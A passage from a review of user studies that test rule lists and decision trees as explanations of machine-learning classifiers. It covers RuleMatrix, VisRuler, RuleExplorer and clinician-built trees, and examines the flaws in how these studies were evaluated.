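| Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, VisRuler | 12 researchers who work with machine learning | none reported |
| Li and colleagues, RuleExplorer | 6, three of them in detailed case studies | 4 finance professionals |
| Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues, guided trees | clinicians, number not stated | all |

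In the RuleMatrix study, participants had a 15-minute tutorial and five minutes of practice, then answered questions about a diabetes network and the 20 rules extracted from it. They got 120 of 126 answers right and took just under 15 minutes on average. Two of the errors came from confusing "above 29" with "below 29" in the answer choices. One participant had trouble understanding that all the conditions in a rule must hold at the same time, which fits Kliegr's finding about "and".

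Reading the display was enough to answer even some questions that seem to measure more than that. In 17 of 18 answers, participants correctly identified the rule under which the network was most likely to be wrong. The display marks the network's known errors with striped bars beside each rule, so they only had to compare the bars. A doctor with a new patient has no bar showing whether the network is wrong, because the outcome is not yet known.

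Participants also predicted the network's answer correctly all 18 times, but each made only two such predictions. A rule list with 90 per cent fidelity will agree with the network on both of two randomly chosen patients 81 per cent of the time, so the test was unlikely to show whether participants understood the network or only the rules.

Ming and colleagues also used the display themselves to look for the network's mistakes. They narrowed the training data to 62 patients who were neither clearly healthy nor clearly diabetic, and for whom the network was only 56 per cent accurate. Adding 31 extra training cases from this group raised average accuracy on test patients from 72.4 to 75.5 per cent, or about six more correct answers among 192 patients. They do not report a comparison with adding 31 randomly chosen cases, so the improvement may not be due to the rules. They acknowledge that they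 have not fully validated the method with experts in fields such as health care.

The VisRuler participants answered 53 of 60 questions correctly about models that predicted how happy countries were. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with the developers' own analysis. Six of the seven wrong answers came from three participants who chose a different model as one of the best, which also changed their answer to the next question. The scores show that most participants could follow the developers' reasoning, but not that this reasoning was the best.

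### Finance professionals with RuleExplorer

RuleExplorer had a more realistic test because its users examined models in their own line of work. A bank account manager and a data scientist studied a random forest that approved or rejected credit card applications. The manager noticed a common rule with unusually low confidence, which covered applicants who had been approved despite having no job, no income and a record of defaults. Most similar applicants had been rejected, so he changed the approved applicants' labels to "rejected". After retraining, the model's accuracy rose from 83.6 to 86.2 per cent.

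The pair then examined the 20 rules with the highest anomaly scores. They attributed two to labelling errors and 16 to spurious associations. One labelling error concerned an 18-year-old applicant with ten years of work experience. After they corrected the labels and added training cases, accuracy reached 88.6 per cent.

These gains are hard to interpret because the same two people helped to create the test. Only about 170 of the 500 test cases came from the original data. The data scientist generated the rest artificially and labelled them together with the manager. Changing the training labels to match the manager's judgement would therefore probably raise accuracy on this test, whether or not his judgement predicted who would repay. Real applicants with known repayment records would provide a better test.

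In the second case study, a junior stock trader found a rule that predicted rising prices for bank shares even though their other measurements suggested stable prices. He knew that these banks had been growing when the training data were collected. Removing the industry variable raised accuracy from 48.9 to 51.2 per cent on bank shares and from 56.3 to 56.5 per cent overall. Further changes to the variables brought overall accuracy to 59.2 per cent. However, he had used the test data to diagnose the problem with bank shares, so the later results were no longer an independent check.

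The case studies show that professionals can use rules to find suspicious cases, but not how much RuleExplorer helped. The manager might have found the 18-year-old just as quickly by sorting the data for impossible combinations of age and experience. Li and colleagues leave a comparison with other displays to future work. The experts also said RuleExplorer increased their trust in the model, but the law students in the bail study trusted a model more when its explanation left out race.

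### Trees built by clinicians

Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues let clinicians choose the tests in a decision tree. The data came from a hospital near Madrid and covered healthy people and patients with diabetes, high blood pressure, both, or both plus another major chronic disease. At each node, the clinicians saw a plot with the patients as dots and the variables as arrows. A long arrow pointing from one group towards another marked a variable that helped separate them. The clinicians used their medical knowledge to choose among these variables.

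They built five trees for different combinations of groups. On test sets with equal numbers of patients from each group, average accuracy ranged from 76.0 to 87.5 per cent, similar to that of trees grown automatically on the same data. The trees correctly classified only 57 to 62 per cent of the patients with the most diseases, and often misclassified these patients as having only diabetes and high blood pressure.

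These figures measure the trees' fidelity to a patient classification system, not their medical accuracy. That system assigned the "true" groups using age, gender, diagnoses and drugs, and the trees used the same kinds of information. The trees were therefore surrogates for the system, and even a perfect match could repeat its mistakes about patients' health.

Medical knowledge did help to explain the trees. About a quarter of the patients in the high blood pressure group had no recorded diagnosis of the condition. Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues say that doctors do not always record a chronic disease when a patient comes in about something else, while the payment system records drugs automatically. This helps explain why one tree checks for diabetes drugs after finding no diabetes diagnosis.

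If the clinicians' choices did not make the trees more accurate, their main benefit would have to be better understanding, which the study did not measure. Some paths contained up to 14 tests, so even a clinician might find them hard to follow. Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues point out that different clinicians might build different trees. Asking several clinicians to build trees independently would show how much the result depends on the builder.

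### Missing studies of maps and sources

Nobody appears to have published a controlled user study of self-organising maps, or of sources separated from measurements, as explanations of a classifier. The closest evidence comes from CRAFT, which separates a network's activations, but the participants in its user study were not experts in the subject of the images. There also seem to be no controlled studies, even from 2025 and 2026, of clinicians using rules or trees extracted from a classifier.

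Researchers could ask doctors to judge from a map which groups of patients are most alike, then compare their answers with the original measurements. This would show whether the map's distorted areas and distances mislead them.

A study of the brain tumour sources should include a control group that sees the average spectrum of each tumour type instead. Some of the sources correlated at 0.999 with these averages, so radiologists might do equally well without signal separation. That result could still show that the spectra were useful, but not that the separation had added anything.

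### Do experts prefer what they already believe?

Ortega-Martorell and colleagues wanted sources that resembled the typical spectrum of each tumour type, partly because they believed clinicians would trust these more. They did not test this. If experts do prefer explanations that match what they already know, their approval is questionable evidence, because a method can win it by showing them something familiar that the classifier may not use.

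Ming and colleagues noted that the diabetes rule about high glucose agreed with common knowledge. That agreement supports the rule as a statement about diabetes, but does not show that the network uses glucose this way. The bank manager also approved of rules that matched his experience, and changed records that did not.

But experts also need prior knowledge to recognise a bad rule. It gave the doctors in the pneumonia case a reason to question the asthma rule, and it let the trader see that the rule for bank shares was odd. An expert who ignored this knowledge would lose their main advantage over the analyst.

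Both points can be true, because experts can use their knowledge to find errors more reliably than to rule them out. Suppose a classifier has 100 rules, ten of which would be harmful to follow. An expert is surprised by six of the harmful rules and nine of the 90 sound ones. Checking these 15 rules would uncover six problems. Four of the other 85 rules, or nearly 5 per cent, would still be harmful, and the expert would have no reason to suspect them. Rejecting every surprising rule without checking it would also discard nine sound rules, which might be the most informative.

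An expert who finds a rule strange also cannot tell from that alone whether the cause is an error in the data, a flaw in the classifier, a poor surrogate or a gap in the expert's own knowledge. The manager knew, for example, that banks sometimes approve applicants who have defaulted before, but the rules he examined rejected all of them. The data scientist explained that such models usually reject these applicants and leave disputed cases to staff.

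Experts can reduce the influence of their expectations by writing them down before they see the explanation. The analyst can then test the rules that surprised the experts, and a random sample of those that did not, by changing the relevant variables and rerunning the classifier.
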